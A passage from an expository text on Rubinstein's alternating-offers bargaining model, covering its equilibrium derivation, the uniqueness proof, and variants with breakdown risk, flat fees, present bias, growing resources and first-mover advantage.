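His share in round 1 is also x, so x = 0.2 + 0.72x, which gives x = 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714. No other share is the same in both rounds. If he expected the whole pie in round 3, he would keep 0.92 in round 1, and if he expected 0.5, he would keep 0.56.

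### The two indifference equations

The same calculation works for any discount factors. Let x be what player 1 keeps when he proposes, and y what player 2 keeps when she proposes. Each proposer offers exactly the responder's continuation value:

x = 1 − δ2·y

y = 1 − δ1·x

Replacing y in the first equation gives x = 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2) and y = (1 − δ1) / (1 − δ1δ2).

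Player 1's offer must leave player 2 indifferent between accepting and refusing. If he offered more than her threshold, he could offer slightly less and she would still accept. Her threshold must equal her continuation value, because with a higher one she would refuse offers better than continuing, and with a lower one she would accept offers that are worse.

With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, player 1 asks for 0.714 of the pie and accepts 0.643 or more, while player 2 asks for 0.357 and accepts 0.286 or more. If the pie is 140 divisible coins, player 1 proposes 100 for himself and 40 for player 2, and she proposes 50 for herself and 90 for him. Receiving 100 coins one round later is worth 90 to him now, and receiving 50 is worth 40 to her.

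The numerator of player 1's share contains δ2, not δ1, because he has to offer player 2 enough to accept now instead of waiting. The shares x and y do not add up to 1, because they belong to different rounds.

Using two divisions avoids the empty threats in Ray's strategies, where both players always propose the same division. Each player accepts less than they ask for, and the difference is exactly what they would lose by waiting a round. When both players have the same δ, x is 1/(1 + δ). In a game with a deadline, the first proposer's share approaches this same value as the deadline moves further away.

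### Checking every change

The equations came from a guess about how the players behave, so it remains to show that the strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Only four kinds of decision come up in the game:

- When player 1 proposes, his strategy brings him 100 coins. If he offers player 2 more than 40, she accepts and he keeps less than 100. If he offers less than 40, she refuses and offers him 90 in the next round, which are worth 81 today.
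- When player 2 proposes, her strategy brings her 50 coins. If she offers player 1 more than 90, she keeps less than 50. If she offers less, he refuses and offers her 40 in the next round, which are worth 32 today.
- When player 1 responds, he can refuse and get 100 coins a round later, which are worth 90. He therefore does best to accept 90 or more and to refuse anything less.
- When player 2 responds, she can refuse and get 50 coins a round later, which are worth 40. She does best to accept 40 or more and to refuse anything less.

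None of this depends on earlier offers, so the check covers every history. But it only tests whether a player can gain by changing one decision and then going back to the original strategy. A player might still gain by changing many decisions together, or infinitely many.

In some infinite games, a plan can pass the test of changing one move at a time and still be bad. For example, a player might win a prize only by carrying on for ever, and get nothing by stopping at any point. The plan "always stop" passes the test, because carrying on once and then stopping also brings nothing, but the player would do better by never stopping. Osborne notes that the test is reliable in the alternating-offers game because refusing for ever is the worst outcome for both players, so no such prize exists.

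Manea (2016) proves in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* that the test works in any game where the distant future matters very little. In the example with 140 coins, suppose a complicated strategy would bring player 1 one coin more than his original strategy, in today's value. After 54 rounds of delay, all 140 coins are worth less than half a coin to him today. He could therefore follow the complicated strategy for 54 rounds, return to the original one, and still be more than half a coin ahead.

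This shortened strategy differs from the original in at most 54 rounds. In the last round where it differs, he makes a single change and then returns to the original strategy. The test has shown that no such change helps, so he loses nothing by undoing it. The change before it is now the last one, and he can undo that too. When he has undone them all, he is playing the original strategy but should still be half a coin ahead of it, which is impossible. So no complicated strategy can bring him an extra coin, and the same argument with more rounds rules out any smaller gain.

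### Why there is no other equilibrium

Rubinstein's 1982 theorem shows that the subgame-perfect equilibrium found above is the only one. It rules out others in which the players' offers depend on what happened earlier, as they do in the Nash equilibria with late agreement. His proof is difficult because it covers every kind of delay cost that meets some general assumptions, as Rasmusen (2001) explains in his notes on the article. Shaked and Sutton (1984) gave a much shorter proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which studies a firm that can, with some difficulty, switch between rival workers.

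The proof shows that the best and worst payoffs a player could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium are the same. Let M1 and m1 be the upper and lower limits of player 1's payoff across all such equilibria of the game in which he proposes first. Let M2 and m2 be the same limits for player 2 in the game in which she proposes first. These limits exist because there is at least one equilibrium, the one already found.

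**Line 1: m1 ≥ 1 − δ2·M2.** If player 2 refuses player 1's offer, she becomes the first proposer one round later. The most she can get then is M2, which is worth δ2·M2 today, so she has to accept any offer above that. Player 1 can offer just above δ2·M2 and keep almost 1 − δ2·M2, so no equilibrium can give him less than 1 − δ2·M2.

**Line 2 (M2 ≤ 1 − δ1·m1).** When player 2 proposes, player 1 can refuse and propose in the next round. He then gets at least m1, which is worth δ1·m1 today. The two players' payoffs add up to at most 1, the whole pie, so player 2 gets at most 1 − δ1·m1, whether they agree now or later.

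**Line 3: m1 ≥ (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).** Substituting line 2 into line 1 gives m1 ≥ 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2·m1. Solving for m1 gives line 3, whose right-hand side is x.

**Line 4: M1 ≤ (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).** Lines 1 and 2 also hold with the players exchanged, so m2 ≥ 1 − δ1·M1 and M1 ≤ 1 − δ2·m2. Together these give M1 ≤ 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2·M1, which rearranges to M1 ≤ x.

**Line 5: m1 = M1 = x.** The least player 1 can get is at least x, and the most is at most x. By the same argument with the players exchanged, player 2 gets exactly y whenever she proposes first.

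In the example, lines 3 and 4 become m1 ≥ 0.2 + 0.72·m1 and M1 ≤ 0.2 + 0.72·M1. Subtracting the first from the second shows that the gap between player 1's best and worst payoffs is at most 0.72 times itself, so it must be zero. This is because his payoff today depends on what he could get two rounds later, when the game and the gap are the same, and discounting over those two rounds shrinks any difference to 72 per cent of its size.

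The strategies follow from the payoffs established in the proof. Binmore and colleagues point out that player 2 must accept player 1's proposal in equilibrium after every history. If she refused it, he could get at most 90 of the 140 coins a round later, worth 81 today, which is less than his equilibrium payoff of 100. Since she accepts his proposal, he must ask for exactly 100 to get that payoff. Refusing is worth 40 to player 2, so she accepts anything above 40 and refuses anything below. She also accepts 40, because otherwise he would have no best offer.

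### Narrowing the thresholds step by step

Manea proves the result differently, by repeatedly removing choices that a player would be foolish to make. A player who refuses an offer can get at most the whole pie one round later, which is worth 0.9 to player 1 and 0.8 to player 2. So player 1 accepts anything above 0.9, player 2 accepts anything above 0.8, and neither has reason to offer more than the other's threshold.

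Player 2 can therefore refuse, offer player 1 just over 0.9 in the next round and keep almost 0.1, which is worth almost 0.08 to her today, so she should refuse any offer below 0.08. Similarly, player 1 should refuse anything below 0.18. Because player 2 should refuse less than 0.08, player 1 can never keep more than 0.92, so refusing an offer is worth at most 0.828 to him. The same reasoning then applies again with these tighter limits.

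| Times repeated | Player 1's threshold is between | Player 2's threshold is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.900 | 0 and 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.180 and 0.828 | 0.080 and 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.310 and 0.776 | 0.138 and 0.552 |
| 5 | 0.518 and 0.693 | 0.230 and 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.619 and 0.652 | 0.275 and 0.305 |
| no limit | 0.643 | 0.286 |

Each repetition shrinks both ranges to 72 per cent of their width, so only the thresholds from the indifference equations remain possible. After one repetition, player 1 can expect to keep between 0.344 and 0.92 when he proposes, which are his shares in games that end after four and three rounds respectively. Binmore and colleagues describe a geometric version of this argument, which Binmore published in 1985. It shows that when a game without a deadline has only one equilibrium outcome, the outcomes of games with a deadline must approach it as the deadline gets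 later.

### What the proof needs

Line 1 of Shaked and Sutton's proof requires both players to know each other's preferences. Player 1 can find an offer that player 2 is certain to accept only because he knows how much she loses by waiting. If he did not know her discount factor δ2, her refusal would give him information about it, so the game in round 3 would differ from the game in round 1, and m1 and M1 would no longer apply to both.

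Line 1 also relies on there being only one responder. Suppose that three players with the same δ must all agree, and that the first to refuse proposes next. Each of the two responders might get as much as M in the next round by refusing, so the proposer can be sure of only 1 − 2δM. If M is the whole pie and δ is more than one half, this is negative, and the proof sets no lower limit on the proposer's share. Ray gives strategies for this range of δ that make many divisions possible.

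The proof requires that the players can cut the pie finely, because player 1 has to offer just over δ2·M2. With whole coins he may have to offer up to a coin more, and this loss recurs each time the argument repeats. When both players have the same δ, the proof allows a gap of up to 1/(1 − δ) coins between the best and worst equilibrium payoffs, which is 10 coins when δ is 0.9 and 100 coins when it is 0.99. So with 100 coins and a δ of 0.99, the proof excludes no division. Binmore and colleagues report that above 0.99 any division of a dollar into whole cents can be an equilibrium outcome. *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* (1990) proves that for a fixed discount rate the equilibrium payoffs all approach Rubinstein's solution as the smallest coin shrinks to zero.

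Finally, the argument fails if neither player is impatient. If both discount factors were 1, line 3 would only show that m1 is at least m1. Ray's strategies would then contain no empty threats, because a player who expects 60 coins in the next round loses nothing by refusing 59 today. Any division could be the outcome. One impatient player is enough. If δ1 is 1 and δ2 is 0.8, the formula gives player 1 the whole pie.

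Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, considers any fixed order of proposers, not only strict turns. For example, player 1 might make three offers for every offer player 2 makes. Under each such order, each player has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff, and nothing is lost through delay.

### Rubinstein's assumptions about preferences

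Shaked and Sutton's proof, as set out above, uses players who value each coin alike and have fixed discount factors. Rubinstein assumed less. As Binmore and colleagues and Rasmusen list them, his conditions are, in words:

- At any given date, a player prefers a larger share to a smaller one.
- A player prefers to get a given share sooner rather than later, and considers any agreement at least as good as never agreeing.
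- If a player would rather have one share now than another share a round later, the same is true in every other round.
- Preferences have no sudden jumps. If a player prefers one agreement to a second by a clear margin, a tiny change in either does not reverse this.
- The larger the share, the more a player must receive in compensation for a round's delay.

Players with a fixed δ meet all these conditions. With a δ of 0.9, a player who could take 45 coins now would wait a round only for at least 50, which is 5 extra, while a player who could take 81 would wait only for at least 90, which is 9 extra. Players who pay a flat fee for each round fail the last condition as stated, because they need the same compensation whatever their share. Rubinstein covered them with a weaker version of that condition.

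The third condition makes round 3 the same as round 1. A player with a debt due on Friday violates this condition, because a day's delay hurts her far more on Friday than on Wednesday. The last condition ensures that the indifference equations have only one solution. Binmore and colleagues show that every solution of those equations is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so if there were two solutions, the equilibrium would not be unique.

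### Agreement in the first round

In the equilibrium, player 2 accepts 40 of the 140 coins in round 1, and neither player ever refuses an offer. But she gets 40 coins only because she could turn down a smaller offer and make her own. If she lost the right to refuse, player 1 would offer her nothing. Similarly, she would offer him 90 coins in round 2 only because he could refuse and propose in round 3.

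As in games with a deadline, the players agree at once because the proposer keeps whatever delay would waste. Agreeing in round 2 would be worth 81 coins to player 1 today and 40 to player 2, a total of 121, while agreeing now gives them 140 to divide. Player 1 can therefore offer player 2 her 40 now and keep 100, which is 19 more than he would get by waiting.

Osborne warns that some variants of the game have equilibria with delay even when both players are rational and know everything, although some immediate agreement would be better for both. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, two players pay the same small fee for each round. This game has several equilibria, and in some of them players refuse offers before they agree. A player may hold back a generous offer because making it would lead both players to switch to an equilibrium that is worse for that player, which is possible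 only when the game has more than one equilibrium.

Disagreement about who will make the next offer can also delay a settlement. Suppose two players are dividing 100 coins, each has a δ of 0.9, and each is sure of making the offer in round 2, the last round. Each expects to take all 100 coins then, which is worth 90 coins now, so no offer in round 1 can satisfy both. Yildiz proves in *Bargaining without common prior* that the players will nevertheless agree at once if they remain optimistic for long enough.

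In the extreme case, each player is sure of making every future offer. Each also expects the opponent to be just as confident in round 2 and to hold out for about 47 coins. Each player therefore expects to keep only about 53 coins in round 2, which are worth about 47 in round 1. The two players' claims add up to about 95 of the 100 coins, so they can agree in round 1.

### Do stationary strategies make sense?

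The equilibrium strategies are stationary, meaning that each player always makes the same proposal and uses the same threshold, whatever happened before. Some economists look only at equilibria of this kind because they are simple. Binmore and colleagues object that a player's strategy also represents the other player's beliefs, so requiring it to be stationary assumes something about what she believes when he departs from his plan. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) likewise argues that equilibrium strategies in general describe both a plan and the considerations that make the plan a good one.

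Suppose player 1's strategy is to ask for 100 of the 140 coins, but he has asked for 120 on each of his last ten turns. If the strategies are stationary, player 2 must still believe that he will ask for 100 next time and would accept 90 if she offered it. Most people would begin to doubt this after two or three turns, and might either prepare to give in or decide that they had misjudged him.

The theorem does not assume stationary strategies. The numbers M1 and m1 cover every subgame-perfect equilibrium, including any in which player 2 becomes willing to accept less after a run of high demands. Such an equilibrium would give player 1 more than 100 coins in some game that starts with his proposal, which line 4 rules out. Manea's proof does not assume stationarity either. When two players know each other's preferences, stationarity follows from subgame perfection.

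This answers the complaint about the method, but player 2's belief is still strange. The model makes her certain of player 1's preferences and certain that both of them will play an equilibrium from now on, so she has to treat ten high demands as ten unrelated mistakes. A real bargainer would more likely conclude that he is more patient than she had supposed, or that he cannot back down. To allow for that conclusion, the game must start with her unsure how patient he is or whether he can back down.

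The reply cannot be used when three or more players must all agree. Osborne notes that the game then has only one stationary equilibrium, but that other subgame-perfect equilibria can produce any division. An economist who picks the stationary equilibrium has to defend the belief directly, and Osborne does not think it is clearly the right choice.

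## Putting the cost of delay into the game

The formulas for the division take δ1 and δ2 as given, but a refusal can reduce the resource's value to the players for several reasons. Players may be impatient, and someone who wants to spend coins now would give up a few to get them a round sooner. The resource may shrink, as when fruit spoils while two traders argue over it. An event outside the players' control, such as a storm that closes the market, may also end the bargaining.

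*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares impatience with the risk of breakdown as reasons to agree early. In its second model, the players don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a probability p that no further offer is possible. If a breakdown leaves both with nothing, a player who expects 50 coins in the next round has only a 1 − p chance of getting them, so 1 − p replaces the discount factor δ.

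When several of these costs apply at once, their discount factors multiply. Suppose two traders are dividing 100 kilos of fruit, 5 per cent of it spoils each day, and each day brings a 10 per cent chance of a storm that leaves them with nothing. Player 1 values a kilo tomorrow as much as 0.98 kilos today, and player 2 values it as much as 0.9. The effective discount factors are then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.838 for player 1 and 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.770 for player 2. Player 1 proposes first and keeps 64.9 kilos.

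Without the spoilage and the storms he would keep 84.7. Both traders are affected equally by these, so the difference in their patience matters less.

In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) predicted behaviour in a bargaining experiment by multiplying each player's discount factor by the probability that the game would continue. Each refusal delayed a player's payment by a week or a month and carried a 25 per cent chance of ending the game, so a player's effective δ was 0.75 times that player's discount factor for the delay.

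### How the division changes with patience

When player 1 proposes first, he keeps x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2). His own δ1 appears only in the denominator, so raising it makes the denominator smaller and his share larger. Player 2 gets the rest, δ2(1 − δ1) / (1 − δ1δ2). Raising δ2 increases the top of this fraction and reduces the bottom, so she gains and he loses. The rates of change are

∂x/∂δ1 = δ2(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)² and ∂x/∂δ2 = −(1 − δ1) / (1 − δ1δ2)².

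If both discount factors start at 0.9, raising δ1 to 0.91 increases player 1's share of 100 coins by 2.6, while raising δ2 to 0.91 instead reduces it by 2.9.

Player 1's patience helps him even though he never has to wait. If player 2 refused his first offer, she would have to offer him δ1·x in round 2, so the more patient he is, the less she would get by refusing.

| δ1 | δ2 | Player 1 keeps | Player 2 gets |
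|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 67.1 | 32.9 |

With discount factors of 0.99 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2, a round's delay loses him a hundredth of his share and her a tenth of hers, a tenfold difference even though the factors look close. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.99 and 0.98, she loses twice as large a fraction as he does. These last two pairs give similar divisions, although the players are far more patient in the second.

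Binmore and colleagues report that, even under Rubinstein's more general assumptions about preferences, replacing player 1 with someone at least as patient never reduces player 1's equilibrium share. One person is at least as patient as another if the first would wait a round for a larger share whenever the second would.

### Shortening the rounds

The rules make a player who has just refused an offer wait a full round before making another. In a real negotiation that player would reply sooner if possible. Binmore and colleagues answer this objection by letting the length of a round, Δ, shrink towards zero. Since δ = e^(−rΔ), player 1's share is

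x = (1 − e^(−r2Δ)) / (1 − e^(−(r1 + r2)Δ)).

For small z, 1 − e^(−z) is almost equal to z. For example, 1 − e^(−0.01) is about 0.00995. When rounds are short, the top of the fraction is therefore close to r2Δ and the bottom is close to (r1 + r2)Δ. The Δ cancels, so x approaches r2/(r1 + r2) as the rounds get shorter.

If player 1 discounts at 10 per cent a year and player 2 at 20 per cent, player 1's share approaches 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, as the time between offers shrinks. If he proposes first, he keeps 69.9 of 100 coins with yearly offers, 66.9 with monthly offers and 66.7 with weekly ones. The limit is the same if player 2 proposes first. It depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so rates of 1 and 2 per cent would give the same division.

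If breakdowns happen at a rate λ, that rate adds to each player's discount rate, because discount factors multiply. Player 1's limiting share becomes (r2 + λ) / (r1 + r2 + 2λ). A λ of 10 per cent a year reduces his share from 66.7 coins to 60. If λ is 100 per cent a year, so that a breakdown would come after a year on average, he gets 52.2.

### Convergence to the Nash bargaining solution

When both players have the same discount rate, the limit is half each. This is also the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. When the rates differ, the limit maximises a weighted product,

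(player 1's share)^(1/r1) × (player 2's share)^(1/r2).

Each player's weight, which economists often call bargaining power, is the inverse of their discount rate, so the more patient player has the larger weight. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the weights are 10 and 5. Since the first is twice the second, the limiting division maximises the square of player 1's share times player 2's share. This product is largest, at 0.148, when player 1 gets two thirds. It is 0.144 if he gets 0.6 and 0.125 if they split equally.

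The two players' equilibrium proposals have the same weighted product. Player 1 proposes x for himself and δ2·y for player 2, while she proposes y for herself and δ1·x for him. Going from his proposal to hers multiplies his share by δ1 and divides hers by δ2. The weights raise his share to the power 1/r1 and hers to the power 1/r2. Since δ1^(1/r1) and δ2^(1/r2) both equal e^(−Δ), the two changes cancel in the product.

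As player 1's share goes from 0 to 1, the weighted product rises to a single peak and then falls. The two proposals have the same product, so they lie on opposite sides of the peak. Shorter rounds bring them closer together, so both approach the peak.

In *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, Yildiz shows that the same property makes it possible to set a deadline without changing the division. Player 1 makes an offer, and player 2 either accepts it or makes a counter-offer one round later. If player 1 rejects the counter-offer, an arbitrator waits another round and then chooses whichever of the two offers has the larger product of shares.

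Suppose there are 100 coins and both players have a δ of 0.9. If player 1 demands 60, player 2 can refuse and offer him 40, which gives the same product of shares. He accepts, because the arbitrator would settle the tie in favour of her offer. The 60 coins she keeps are worth 54 in round 1, more than the 40 he offered. If he demands only 50, she accepts, but she would also have accepted a little less for herself. His best demand is 52.6, as in the game with no last round.

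The weights depend on how the model measures payoffs. A player with a δ of 0.9 who values every coin equally ranks agreements by 0.9^t times the share, where t is the number of rounds of delay. Squaring these values leaves the ranking unchanged, but the player now seems to have a δ of 0.81 and to value shares by their squares. The discount rate has doubled and the weight has halved, but the player's choices and the predicted division are the same. Binmore and colleagues therefore caution against reading too much into the weights.

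Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved that in the model with a risk of breakdown, the equilibrium also approaches a Nash bargaining solution as that risk becomes negligible. Both players face the same risk, so the weights are equal, and the players' attitudes to risk determine the division.

### What risk aversion does

A risk-averse person prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. If player 2 values a share by its square root, a 50 per cent chance of 100 coins is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to her, the same as 25 coins for certain.

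Suppose she bargains with a player 1 who cares only about the average, and each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk of breakdown. Player 1 keeps 70.1 coins and offers her 29.9. If she refused, she would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping 36.9 coins in the next round, an average of 33.2. She still accepts 29.9 to avoid the risk of getting nothing. If she too cared only about the average, she would get 47.4.

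As the risk of breakdown approaches zero, player 1's share approaches two thirds, the division that maximises his share times the square root of hers. Her risk aversion reduces her share by the same amount as having twice his discount rate would in a game without breakdowns.

The effect of risk aversion is less clear when a refusal only causes delay. The equilibrium then involves no gamble, and the square root simply describes how slowly the value of a share rises with its size. Kohlscheen and O'Connell solved this game for a broad family of curved payoff functions in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*. They found that risk aversion can raise a player's payoff, which contradicts a theorem Alvin Roth published in 1985.

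Private information can also change the effect of risk aversion. In Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. A player's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent in this model, which does not happen in Nash's theory when the possible agreements involve no risk. A player may even want to seem more risk-averse than he is.

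### A flat fee for each round

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) also solved the game for players who pay a flat fee, such as a lawyer's daily charge, for each round without agreement.

Suppose two players are dividing 100 coins, and player 1 pays 1 coin for each round of delay while player 2 pays 2. If player 1 would keep 50 coins in round 3, he would accept 49 in round 2, leaving 51 for player 2. Waiting for those 51 coins is worth 49 to her in round 1, so he can offer her 49 and keep 51.

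Each time we repeat this reasoning, Player 1's share rises by another coin, the difference between the fees, until he has all 100. This division is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. Player 2 accepts a share of zero because if she refused, she would pay 2 coins to win 1 in the next round.

If player 1 has the higher fee, player 2 takes everything whenever she proposes. In round 1, waiting for 100 coins at a cost of 1 is worth 99 to her, so he offers her 99 and keeps 1, the amount of her fee. Even a tiny difference in fees produces these extreme results. With discounting, a player loses less by waiting as her share shrinks, which limits how far the other player can reduce it. A flat fee sets no such limit because it stays the same whatever her share.

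The result is stranger still if one player can demand more than there is to divide. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) studies a seller and a buyer haggling over a price. Suppose the good is worth nothing to the seller and 100 coins to the buyer, the seller pays a fee of 1 coin a round and the buyer pays 2, and the rules allow prices up to 150. The seller asks for 150 and the buyer accepts at once, because refusing would only let her buy at 149 one round later, after another fee of 2. She loses 50 coins and would have done better not to bargain at all. If she can walk away during the talks, the price cannot exceed 100.

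A flat fee for each round of delay is also a form of discounting. A player who values an agreement at her share minus c per round of delay ranks agreements the same way as one who discounts by e^(−c) a round and values a share s at e^s. But e^0 is 1, so even an agreement that gives her nothing has positive value, and she prefers to reach it sooner. Schweighofer-Kodritsch interprets this preference as a cost of haggling, in addition to any impatience for the coins.

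If both players pay the same fee per round, many divisions are possible in equilibrium. When the fee is 10 coins, the first proposer can keep anything from 10 to 100 coins. If he keeps 60, for example, player 2 gets 40. She could refuse and keep 50 in the next round, but she would also have 40 after paying the fee.

The players may also agree late. In one equilibrium, both refuse every offer for four rounds and split the coins equally in round 5. Each receives 50 coins but has paid 40 in fees, for a net gain of 10. If either player tries to settle earlier, both switch to an equilibrium in which the other would take all 100 coins in the next round. After the 10-coin fee for waiting, that is worth 90 to the other player, who therefore refuses anything less. Whoever tried to settle can keep at most 10, no more than by continuing to wait.

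Binmore and colleagues point out that shorter rounds do not solve this problem. If delay costs each player 10 coins a day, an equilibrium can still involve nearly five days of refusals, however quickly the offers follow one another.

### Present bias

With a constant δ, a player loses the same fraction of value going from round 1 to round 2 as going from round 5 to round 6. Someone with present bias minds a delay most when it postpones something available now. The usual model of present bias values a coin t rounds away at β·δ^t, with β below 1.

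Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is 0.95. Today, the player values 100 coins in the next round at 76, and 110 coins in the round after that at 79.4, so the player plans to wait for the 110. In the next round, however, the 100 coins are available at once and the 110 are worth only 83.6, so the player takes the 100.

This reversal breaks Shaked and Sutton's proof, which uses the players' payoffs but not when they receive them. For this player, 76 coins now and 100 coins in the next round have the same value today. One round earlier, the player values the first at 57.8 coins and the second at 72.2. To find the player's acceptance threshold in that earlier round, we need to know how long the agreement will take as well as what it is worth.

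Schweighofer-Kodritsch's *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (2018) solved the problem by working directly with the threats that support each equilibrium. If players value every additional coin equally, the equilibrium is unique as long as no later round of delay reduces the value of a coin to either player by a larger fraction than the first does. The players then agree at once, and the division depends only on how each discounts a single round of delay, so the earlier formulas still work with β·δ in place of δ. If player 2 has a constant δ of 0.9, the player in the example would keep 69 of 100 coins without present bias but keeps only 31.6 with it.

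The bias has a different effect if the talks are quick but the payments are slow, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. From round 2 on, all payments lie in the future, so only the responder in round 1 can be tempted by immediate money. Suppose both players have a δ of 0.9 and a β of 0.8, with no risk of breakdown. The responder in round 1 could refuse and keep 52.6 coins in round 2, but values them at only 37.9, so the first proposer keeps 62.1. If even an immediate agreement paid out a week later, the responder would be in a stronger position and would hold out for 47.4.

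The equilibrium may not be unique if a player has the opposite tendency and minds a delay in the near future more than one that starts now. In an example from Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Od makes the first offer to Eve. Each loses 10 per cent of the value in the first round of delay. In a second round, Eve loses another 10 per cent but Od loses 55 per cent. In one equilibrium, Od offers nothing in round 1 and Eve refuses. In round 2 she offers him 47.4 of the 100 coins and he accepts.

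Both would gain if Od offered 50 coins in round 1, but Eve would refuse that too and then offer him only 19.2 in round 2. He would accept, because another refusal would return them to the beginning, with his 47.4 coins two rounds away and worth only 0.9 × 0.45 × 47.4 = 19.2 to him. Knowing this, Eve refuses anything below 72.7 in round 1. Od could therefore keep at most 27.3 coins by settling immediately, but waiting for 47.4 is worth 42.6 to him. If offers follow one another quickly enough, even a very slight bias of this kind makes delay possible.

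### A resource that grows

Delay in these examples wastes value. If the resource grows, however, waiting can be best for the players jointly. One reason it might grow, given by Anderhub, Güth and Marchand (2002) in *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games*, is that a later agreement can draw on more information.

They calculated the equilibria of several three-round games in which player 1 proposes in rounds 1 and 3, the players divide whole German marks, and an indifferent responder refuses. In one game, the players have 10 marks to divide in round 1, 20 in round 2 and 30 in round 3. Player 1 would keep 29 marks in round 3. Less than that is available in both earlier rounds, so the players agree in round 3.

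In another game the amounts are 10, 25 and 10. Player 1 would keep 9 marks in round 3, so player 2 offers him 10 in round 2 and keeps 15. They don't agree in round 1 because there are only 10 marks to divide and player 2 can get 15 by waiting. In both games the players settle when the resource is largest. An agreement is possible only if there is enough to give each player at least their continuation value.

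If the resource grows at a steady rate g that is lower than both players' discount rates, waiting still reduces its value to them, so they agree at once. Growth lowers each player's effective discount rate by g, and as the rounds get shorter, player 1's share approaches (r2 − g) / (r1 + r2 − 2g). With discount rates of 10 and 20 per cent and growth of 5 per cent, player 1 gets three quarters instead of two thirds. Growth therefore increases the more patient player's share, and spoilage has the opposite effect.

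When a project has a fixed starting cost, players may do better to wait even if its value grows more slowly than they discount. Suppose the value grows by 5 per cent a year, starting costs 100 coins, and both players discount at 10 per cent a year. If the project is worth 110 today, they can divide 10 coins now or 15.5 in a year, so they should wait. If it is worth 400, waiting a year raises the amount to divide from 300 to 320, less than 7 per cent, so they should settle now. The best time to settle is when the project is worth 200, because the amount to divide is then growing at the discount rate.

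Breccia (2006), in *Sequential Bargaining in a Stochastic Environment*, analysed a similar problem with random growth. A firm and a union bargain over a fixed wage before the firm pays to start a project with an uncertain cash flow. They agree at once if the cash flow starts above a certain level, and otherwise wait until it reaches that level. The delay is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one side better off without hurting the other. The two sides would settle sooner, at a lower cash flow, if they bargained cooperatively under Nash's axioms.

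Merlo and Wilson (1995), in *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, allowed for any number of players and let chance determine both the size of the resource and the order of moves. In *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* (1997), they assumed that the players share a discount factor and can divide the resource in any proportion. They proved that each player then has only one stationary subgame-perfect payoff, and that these payoffs are efficient even when agreement comes late.

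## Working out what the first move is worth

First-mover advantage is the share a player gets by proposing first minus the share that player would get by proposing second in the same game. When two players with a δ of 0.9 divide 100 coins and there is no deadline, the first proposer keeps 52.63 coins but would get only 47.37 by going second. The advantage is therefore 5.26 coins, twice the amount by which the first proposer's share exceeds half.

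With a common δ and no deadline, the two shares are 1/(1 + δ) and δ/(1 + δ), so the advantage is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). For 100 coins:

| δ | Proposing first | Proposing second | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 0.5 |

If the players differ in patience, player 1 gets x by proposing first and δ1·x by proposing second. The difference is

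(1 − δ1)(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

Swapping δ1 and δ2 doesn't change the value of the first move, so it is worth the same to both players. In the earlier example with 140 coins and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, player 1 gets 100 coins when moving first and 90 when moving second, and player 2 gets 50 and 40, so the first move is worth 10 coins to each.

The advantage of moving first is at most the fraction of value that the more patient player loses by waiting a round. If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.99 and player 2 has 0.9, player 1 gets 91.7 of 100 coins by going first and 90.8 by going second, so his patience matters far more than the order. With flat fees of 1 and 2 coins a round, the player with the lower fee gets 100 coins by going first and 99 by going second.

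A deadline can make going first a disadvantage. In the two-round game with a δ of 0.9, the first player gets 10 coins and the second gets 90, because the second player makes the last offer.

### Where the advantage comes from

The proposer has an advantage because they keep the coins saved by settling at once. With no deadline and δ = 0.9, a refusal in round 1 would destroy 10 of the 100 coins, so player 1 saves those 10 coins by making an offer that player 2 accepts.

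Player 1's advantage is 5.3 coins instead of 10 because player 2 would have the same power in round 2. A refusal in that round would destroy 9 coins, which counts in her favour, and a refusal in round 3 would destroy 8.1, which counts in his. The sum 10 − 9 + 8.1 − 7.29 + … is 5.3.

The first proposer's advantage shrinks as offers become more frequent, because rejecting an offer then delays agreement by less. Suppose the players are dividing $1 million and both discount at 5 per cent a year. The first proposer gets about $12,500 more than half with yearly offers, $1,040 with monthly offers, $240 with weekly offers and $34 with daily offers. The gap between the two players' shares is twice these amounts. For short rounds, it is close to rΔ/2 of the total, where r is the annual discount rate and Δ is the time between offers in years. Halving the time between offers therefore roughly halves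 the gap.

Some object that the alternating-offers game favours whoever starts, but Binmore and colleagues reply that this objection "evaporates" when rounds are short. The size of the advantage depends on how much money is lost in each round, not only on how many days the round lasts. If a strike destroyed 1 per cent of the $1 million every week, weekly offers would give the first proposer about $2,500 more than half.

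### One side makes every offer

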